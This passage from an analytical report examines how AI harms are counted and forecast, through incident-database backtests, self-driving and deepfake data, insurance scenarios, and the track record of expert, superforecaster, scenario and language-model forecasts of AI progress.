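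For the backtest, the team predicted the counts for 2022 to 2024 from earlier years and compared the results with a baseline that carried the recent average forward. The model did not beat this baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The team considers this a good tradeoff because a forecast of acceleration is most useful when incidents accelerate. However, a simple extension of recent growth would have been a fairer baseline, since a flat average is easy to beat in a surge. The team also used the errors from these three years to adjust the model's intervals, so the same years can't be used to test whether those intervals are reliable.

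The range of 6 to 11 looks too narrow. The model lets the growth rate change in 2021, which leaves only about four full years of data for estimating the new rate. Under the random-walk formula for technology trends, a five-year forecast from four yearly changes has an error variance 11.25 times that of a single year's change. If 6 to 11 is a 90% interval, it is wide enough only if yearly growth typically varies by no more than about 8 percentage points around its average. That would be very steady for a series that surged in its last full year.

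The team lists other limits. Its model leaves out future policies and assumes that growth never levels off, although AI use presumably will at some point. It covers only public incidents, under definitions that may change. One person had compiled half of the reports in the database. If that person stopped, the rate of new reports could suddenly halve, and a second equally active contributor could raise it by half, with no change in harm either way. Mengesha and colleagues also found that only 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

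The forecast is therefore most useful to people whose workload depends on recorded incidents, such as the database's editors or the staff of an agency that reviews reports. The team also recommends that policy target the three fastest-growing types of harm. That doesn't follow from the forecast, since those types may have grown fastest only because journalists became more interested in them.

### Checking news reports against mandatory ones

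To check how closely a news-based count follows real events, researchers need nearly complete records of those events. California has such records for self-driving cars because companies that test them on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the 75 self-driving incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected from the media between July 2014 and February 2025.

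From 2019 on, the correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. One series therefore explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at a two-month lag, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether the media reports at least indicate the general state of a risk. They borrowed the idea of phases from public health, where officials had to act during the COVID-19 pandemic without reliable case numbers. Their six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" here means that a harm persists at a steady level. They used rules to assign each month to a phase based on the level of incidents and their recent trend.

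The media series and the official series fell in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the media reports gave almost no indication of the phase in the official records. A program that searches for sudden changes found five in the collision reports and three in the media reports, and only two matched.

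The media-based measure of risk failed most clearly in October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero, but the measure rose because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage. Anyone who extended the media trend would have forecast more harm just after the main source of harm had stopped operating.

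Small numbers explain some of the poor match. If California averaged 9 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database captured a random 7% of them, the correlation between the two series would be only about 0.4 even without bias, because a series with less than one incident a month is mostly noise. The two sources also cover different incidents. The database includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision, while the state's records cover only companies' tests on its own roads. The study shows that this database is a poor guide to these collisions, but it can't separate the effect of media bias from that of sparse data.

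Mileage records make it possible to calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat and the rate per mile declined gradually. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents from inside and outside California by miles driven only in California.

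They also produced a twelve-month forecast of 0.8 incidents a month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes impossible negative values because the method treats counts as if they could take any value. They recommend models designed for counts. A Poisson model with the same average would predict between 0 and 2 incidents in about 95% of months.

### Deepfakes without a denominator

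Nobody has to report deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, audio or video made with AI, and the number of people who make them is unknown. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use.

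A regression then predicted incidents from this index, the passage of time and the number of Google searches for "deepfake". The measure of excess risk was what remained after subtracting this prediction. It jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, although the raw count surged only in 2023. Repeating the analysis with different settings still showed a lasting change from low to high risk, though its date moved to as early as September 2021.

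The trend after the jump is much less clear. When the program could divide the series more finely, the last eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any period. Yet the measure of excess risk was back near its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Under the same six-phase scheme, those months count as "endemic and mitigated" with the coarse division and "rare and mitigated" with the fine one. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk has really returned to normal or the number of stars has just grown faster than the number of incidents.

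GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use. People can make deepfakes on commercial websites without using GitHub, and programmers may star a tool they never run. If stars doubled while the number of deepfakes quadrupled, the index would make each deepfake look twice as harmful as it was.

Abraham and colleagues made three forecasts of monthly deepfake incidents over the following year.

| Method | Forecast per month | 95% interval | What it assumes |
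|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Incidents settle at a new, higher level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Recent growth continues |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |

The highest and lowest intervals do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong about the average. The mean of the three forecasts, 9.3, lies outside two of the three intervals, so it is hardly a consensus. Each method handles the recent surge differently, and it is not yet clear from the data which is right. The deepfake counts also varied nearly twice as much as a Poisson model would predict, because a single famous victim can lead to many reports. The January forecast for the whole database assumed that incidents occur independently, which probably makes its intervals too narrow as well.

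### Why judge phases instead of forecasting counts

After these results, Abraham and colleagues recommend that panels of experts judge which phase a harm is in, using the statistics as one input. An expert on self-driving cars knows facts that incident counts don't include, such as which companies operate where. From the incident reports, the team identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival as a competitor in 2022, and its departure in 2023. Each changed how many autonomous miles, and therefore collisions, people could expect.

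A forecast of a harm's phase is also more directly useful for decisions than a forecast of its monthly incident count. A regulator might only monitor a rare harm but investigate one that is expanding rapidly, and the difference between nine and twelve incidents a month next year matters little to that choice.

Experts can also judge whether anyone can respond to a harm. Two harms with the same trend so far can develop very differently depending on that response. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company stopped its tests within days. Deepfake tools, by contrast, have no single operator for a regulator to contact, and programmers had copied them thousands of times before any rules existed.

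The evidence that experts would do better is still weak. The team members interpreted the reports themselves instead of convening an independent panel, and they already knew the industry's history. They also concede that their turning points mark changes in deployment rather than in risk per mile. A proper test would have outside experts assign phases without seeing the official records, then compare their answers with those from a simple rule.

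Judgements about phases can also influence the data. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran an article headed "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues cite the article as a sign of public demand for such statements. The article could also raise the count, because its readers may report cases they would otherwise have ignored.

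### Dividing incidents by use

Where no official record exists, researchers can try to estimate harm and exposure separately. Mengesha and colleagues did this for American users who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also disclosed how often its models give undesired responses in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures with estimates of the number of American chatbot users.

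| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of harmful responses rose. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". Their other labels are "escalating", when exposure and harm per exposure both rise; "receding", when both fall; and "concentrating", when fewer people are exposed but each faces a greater risk. They leave a case unclassified if the evidence is too weak to tell.

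The levels in the table are probably too high. OpenAI measured undesired responses in conversations chosen for their difficulty, and models are likely to do better in ordinary ones. The estimates also apply one company's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. The direction of change is more credible, but only moderately so. After allowing for uncertainty in the four estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and no clear classification 32%.

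Insurers would like a single rate of harm for all advanced AI, comparable to road deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, attempts the closest approximation that public data allow. Its ratio compares an index of incidents with an index of usage from 2023 to 2025. The ratio is meant to show only whether incidents are growing faster or slower than use, because the underlying figures are too different to give an actual rate of harm.

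The incident index averages four series: entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, a combined series for OpenAI, and another for Anthropic. The company series include banned accounts, content removals and reports of child abuse material. The usage index covers users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the tokens that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts double to balance the measures of consumer use. Trout and colleagues divide each series by its 2023 value, where one exists, before averaging.

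Several of these series measure the response to harm as much as harm itself. If Anthropic gets better at finding abusive accounts and bans more of them, the incident index rises even though its users may be safer. The lawsuits include copyright disputes, which are little help in predicting whether an AI agent will make a harmful mistake. The AI Incident Database is also subject to all the filters described above.

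Gaps and unusual events have a large effect on such short series. OpenAI's figures under European content rules begin only in 2024, and Anthropic reported no child abuse material in 2023, so neither series has a usable starting value. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links after dropping the feature. The clean-up would have made up more than 80% of its voluntary content removals that year. Trout and colleagues left it out, which seems right. Including it could have made one administrative act look like a surge in incidents.

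The choice of average also affects the result. Suppose that four measures of usage grow 2-fold, 3-fold, 4-fold and 50-fold. Their arithmetic mean, which Trout and colleagues use, is about 15. Their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, is about 6. If incidents grew 10-fold, AI would seem to be getting safer by the arithmetic mean but more dangerous by the geometric mean. A forecaster who extends the ratio therefore assumes that no single series, such as the number of tokens, will come to dominate the index.

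### Why rare, severe events escape the count

Trout and colleagues think that AI models have become more accurate, but that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death suits of 2025. A count of incidents gives both the same weight, so a disaster caused by an AI system might add only one to the AI Incident Database's total of 1,460.

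Incident records often lack the information needed to weight incidents by severity. When Abraham and colleagues tried to do this for self-driving cars, the available severity ratings put no incident in the highest category, although the data included fatal crashes. The ratings seem to have measured impact on national security or society rather than physical injury.

Even with better ratings, there would be too few severe cases to learn from. Suppose 999 incidents in 1,000 cost $100,000 and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $10.1 million. A database of 1,460 such incidents would have a 23% chance of containing no $10 billion case, and its average would then be $100,000, about a hundredth of the true one. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this, most of the expected loss comes from rare, extreme events that may not have happened yet.

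A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event with a constant yearly rate hasn't happened in n years, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n a year. Four years without an AI catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 months. It would take 300 such years to establish with the same confidence that catastrophes happen less than once a century. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant for AI. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, so last year's losses came from agents that could complete tasks only about an eighth as long as today's agents can.

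Count models also tend to treat incidents as independent, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect in one of those models could harm thousands of firms on the same day.

Insurers deal with similar problems in hurricanes and cyberattacks by modelling scenarios. They describe an event, work out who would be affected, and estimate the damage, rather than extrapolating from past losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms and 30% of them depend on the same AI model. If the model fails for three days and half of the dependent firms lose $200,000 each, the total loss is 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $300 million. Insurers generally call losses in the hundreds of millions catastrophic, and this one could occur even if the incident record contained nothing like it.

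The calculation shows which facts the insurer should collect. The insurer can find out how many customers rely on each model and test how long they take to switch to another. Trout and colleagues also recommend realistic tests of AI agents as a substitute for missing loss data. Such tests can measure common failures well, but they rarely reveal an event that happens once in a million tasks or only when many agents interact.

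A scenario gives the size of a loss without its probability. Insurers often set aside capital for a loss expected once in 200 years, but no one has 200 years of data on AI, so the probability has to come from expert judgement. Its results can also depend heavily on assumptions about how people would react. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI. They cite as a precedent the sudden collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the estimated loss comes from the reaction of insurers and companies, which is the part of the scenario with the least data.

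## How forecasts by experts, scenario writers and AI systems turned out

When insurers and governments can't estimate a probability from past events, they have to ask people who know the subject. Several groups have collected such forecasts about AI since 2022, and enough of the questions have now resolved for a first check of the forecasts' accuracy. Most of the resolved questions are about capability, a few are about adoption, and almost none are about harm.

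### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In mid-2025, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then.

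Four of the resolved questions asked about AI test results. One concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The others concerned MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

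| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The same advances in language models raised all four results, so the forecasters' record is worse than one bad miss but much better than four independent ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

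The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed far less than either group had predicted. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects, and not only from knowing more about AI.

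Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or figures that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

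### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, drew a very different group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI reported the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI.

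| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey medians were too low by 20 points on Cybench and 13 on OSWorld, too high by 7 on SWE-bench Verified, and almost exact on the other two benchmarks. The trend curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted at about the same time were also too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, by similar amounts. The curves were much too low on RE-Bench, although that forecast was for ordinary scaffolds and the survey respondents were forecasting the best result with any scaffold. The respondents, who had good information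 about the field, did about as well as the curves on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified and probably better on RE-Bench.

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of lucky timing. On 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who responded before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who responded afterwards. Combining the two groups produced the overall median of 40%.

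On SWE-bench Verified, flaws in the test may have caused much of the apparent overestimate. Epoch AI doubted this in its review, because earlier analyses had found that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's later audit implies that even a model that always wrote correct code would score only about 84%. That limit isn't quite firm, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems, perhaps because some had seen the expected answers in training. Still, the forecast score of 88% would have been nearly impossible to reach.

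Respondents could add 80% intervals, and 111 to 149 people gave usable ones for each question. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, with individual benchmarks ranging from 70% (Cybench) to 87% (SWE-bench Verified). The average is close to the 80% expected under good calibration, but the five benchmarks provide only five tests of calibration, because everyone answering a question was forecasting the same outcome.

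### The expert panel

Since June 2025, FRI has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it surveys the same people every month until 2028. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. For many questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. Repeating the survey lets FRI see who changes their mind and, eventually, whose forecasts were most accurate.

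*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty the other 49%. A planner who consults a single expert will therefore see about half of the uncertainty. She would have to widen a typical expert's interval by about 40% to include the disagreement between experts.

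One coding forecast was out of date within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of the best accuracy AI models would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model at the test's launch had solved none of them without outside tools. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

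The forecast did miss, but by less than it seems. A reader commented on FRI's article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so a score of 14% is about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If those 15 are a random sample of hard problems, the 95% interval for the model's true success rate is 15% to 58%. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The test's problems also change over time, and the forecast is about the best score on any set, so a lucky score counts permanently, while an unlucky one can be replaced by a higher score later.

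In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest task horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The question stays open until the end of December, but that result already exceeds the public's median and is within 20 minutes of the experts'.

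The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend. They forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours at the survey's launch to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, METR's rate for the whole period since 2019. At METR's rate since 2024, it would have reached 11 hours by then. The same experts gave 2030 as their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Even at the seven-month rate, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to eight hours by autumn 2027, so the experts must have either expected progress to slow sharply or answered the two questions without comparing them. Superforecasters had been more cautious than experts in 2022, but here they expected faster progress, with a median of 2028.

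AI systems have probably outpaced an earlier forecast from the panel too. In 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath's three easier tiers, and GPT-6 Astra has since saturated the hardest tier.

### Revenue and other measures of adoption

The largest error in AI Digest's survey was on revenue. Respondents expected AI to advance very quickly, but their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

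Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the three companies' end-of-2024 revenue at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the stated value. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure would have given about $22 billion, closing two-fifths of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

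LEAP's questions about use have the same weakness. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. FRI had told panelists that the current share was 2%, based on an early version of a study, but a later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecast is nine times the 2% figure but 4.4 times the newer midpoint. Experts who reasoned from growth rates might have answered 37% if they had seen the newer figure, while those who estimated the 2030 level directly would still have answered 18%.

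Murphy and colleagues also report that the median expert expects self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The share would have to roughly double every year for six years. The median forecast for the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship or emotional support is 15%, up from 6%. None of these questions has resolved, so evidence on how well experts predict adoption still comes largely from one question about revenue.

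### Forecasts of danger and alarm

The questions in AI Digest's survey that came closest to measuring harm were about OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. At the time, the company rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy, the ability to act without human control, would do the same. Both ratings rose. Respondents gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 40% chance for persuasion.

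In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system, dropping persuasion and changing how it tracked weapons risks. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that neither the persuasion question nor the weapons question could be resolved, but in the final results the weapons question counts as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard.

The forecasters look skilled only if the weapons question is excluded. With it, the medians on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. These ratings describe what a company believes its models could do, so even a perfect score would give readers little information about how much harm people suffered.

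Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a small round number.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

Scenario writers describe one path in detail, which makes their work harder to score. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI companies automate their own research, and progress accelerates until AI far exceeds human abilities.

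The scenario starts with a projection of the leading company's computing power, followed by an estimate of when an AI could replace its best programmers. Once such an AI exists, faster research shortens the time to each later stage. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the estimate for programmers, which gives a substantial chance of such an AI by 2027, assuming no catastrophe, major supply chain disruption, or slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were short, but they did not fully fit the assumption that companies would not slow down.

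A later version of the model relies heavily on the task horizon. Its inputs include a starting horizon, a doubling time, and the horizon an AI must reach before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one.

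A simplified calculation shows how much these inputs matter. It starts from a horizon of 1.5 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate, while reaching one year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. Together, the two revisions bring the date forward by two years. The change in the required horizon is a judgement that no benchmark can settle. The full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way.

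The AI 2027 team also graded its scenario and concluded that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised. At that pace, an indicator expected to rise by 20 points would rise by 13. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028. This assumes that the pace stays constant, but the April update already described progress in AI coding as faster than the team had expected.

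Authors who grade their own work know what they meant by a vague passage, while outsiders have to guess. But they also choose which passages to grade, how to combine a benchmark score with a revenue figure, and when a near miss counts, and all of these choices can favour them even if they are honest. In this case the grade was unflattering, which makes it more credible. However, a single pace for a whole scenario can't show whether the authors' probabilities were right, because a scenario contains only one outcome for each event.

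The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, keeps a public scorecard of its predictions but doesn't give probabilities for them. Of 69 graded predictions, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Neither figure measures skill without probabilities, because a forecaster could score 100% by predicting only safe things, while 48% would be excellent for long shots.

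Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, registered her 2025 forecasts in AI Digest's survey, whose organisers wrote the questions and decided the outcomes. She came third. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Her next forecasts of capability were too low. In January 2026 the longest task horizon at 50% success was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

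### Why a date can move later while AI improves

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026 it was August 2028. Over the same period, models' test scores exceeded most forecasts.

The question's definition explains some of this. A single system has to pass several specific tests, including a kind of Turing test and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Companies have little commercial reason to build or demonstrate a system that can pass them all, so the date depends partly on whether anyone tries.

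Forecast dates also move later simply because time passes without the event. If an event has the same chance of happening every month, and a year passes without it, the median date moves exactly a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the chance. A later date is evidence of slower progress only if it has moved by more than the passage of time would explain. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later in May 2025, earlier in April 2026 and, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), slightly earlier again in August 2026.

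### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts, and they are cheap enough to ask thousands of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people on events that haven't happened yet, so the models can't have read the answers. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 AI systems had matched skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. In September an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, one of the forecasting site's regular tournaments.

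AI matched superforecasters sooner than they had expected. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, their median forecast was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench in 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that FRI's summary of that survey doesn't match the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer.

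Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives good reason to doubt early claims that AI systems had matched superforecasters. In March 2026, ForecastBench's preliminary ranking placed four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters' median. By April only one remained above it, because more questions had resolved. On questions taken from prediction markets, superforecasters then had a Brier score of about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system (lower is better).

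Metaculus has run its own contests between bots and professional forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* collects the results for four quarters. The bots trailed by 11 points on Metaculus's scale in the third quarter of 2024, by 9 in the next, and by 18 and 20 in the first two quarters of 2025. Each figure is uncertain by around 10 points, so the gap may not have grown, but it wasn't closing. The professionals still won the contest from January to April 2026, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). A cup victory a few months later could reflect rapid improvement, but it could also reflect luck, because the winner among many entrants usually scores above its true ability.

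*AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on an older group of papers that claimed parity based on backtests, because information about the outcomes often leaked to the models through their training data or search results.

### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models do worse on one type of forecast. To get time series whose future no model could have read about, they had AI players compete in a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. They stopped each game partway through, described the situation to a language model, and asked it to forecast values such as a player's treasury or population.

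For each value, the model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. They compared the scores of about 28 models with the models' ratings on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rank correlation was +0.67 at the shortest lead time, meaning that more capable models tended to forecast better, but −0.42 at the longest, where they tended to forecast worse.

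The upper percentiles of more capable models' forecasts can be far too high because these models detect exponential growth and extrapolate it with confidence. Their 90th percentile rises with the trend, so it greatly overshoots when a war or a collapse ends the growth. Their low estimates barely change.

Scores based on one threshold can hide this error completely. Suppose two models forecast next month's infections, and both give a 70% chance of more than 300. The outcome is 200, so both have a Brier score of 0.49. But one model's 90th percentile is 2,000 and the other's is 20,000. The standard penalty for that percentile is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first model's penalty is 180 and the second's is 1,980. In the strategy game, more capable models did worse on the full score but better on yes-or-no questions, where the correlation between capability and performance was +0.45.

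To find out what triggers the reversal, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public health measure brings them down. More capable models did worse on these series (a correlation of −0.62), but they did better on a second set in which growth was linear before the fall (+0.61). The reversal therefore requires fast growth followed by a break in the trend, not just a collapse.

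The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because the trend broke, which could exaggerate the effect. Their test on measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962 is fairer because it used every season with adequate records. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. They found no reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

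Telling the models what the numbers represented restored the advantage of capable models on COVID-19 but made no difference on hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation but still extrapolated the trend. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Many indicators of AI ecosystems look like the early part of these series. Revenue, task horizons and recorded incidents have all grown exponentially, and nobody knows whether or when that trend will end. ForecastBench's Brier scores might not reflect the resulting forecast errors, because the scores are based on yes-or-no questions. A planner who wants an AI system's forecast of incidents in 2028 should therefore ask for the full range of outcomes it predicts and check how the system has scored on ranges at similar lead times.

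So far, though, people have mostly made the opposite mistake about AI. A model that boldly extended the growth of AI revenue would have beaten AI Digest's respondents in 2025. It could keep beating them for years and then make one enormous error when the growth ends, so a good record during the growth is little evidence of how it would do at that point. It is also somewhat uncertain how far the result applies to current systems, because the most capable model tested rated 155 on Epoch's index, while GPT-6 Astra rates 167. Most of the tests also limited how long models could reason, but in the strategy game the reversal was stronger among models that reasoned as usual (−0.56).

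People's general forecasting accuracy has also been a poor guide to their forecasts about AI. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched the experts overall but assigned less than half as much probability to the AI outcomes that occurred. FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI, so we can't yet use their record to judge whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

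### Ambiguous questions and few answers

Some forecasts disagree because the questions were worded differently. In a RAND review drafted mostly by language models, Sarma and colleagues describe a survey in which AI researchers answered two similar questions. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the same definition differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

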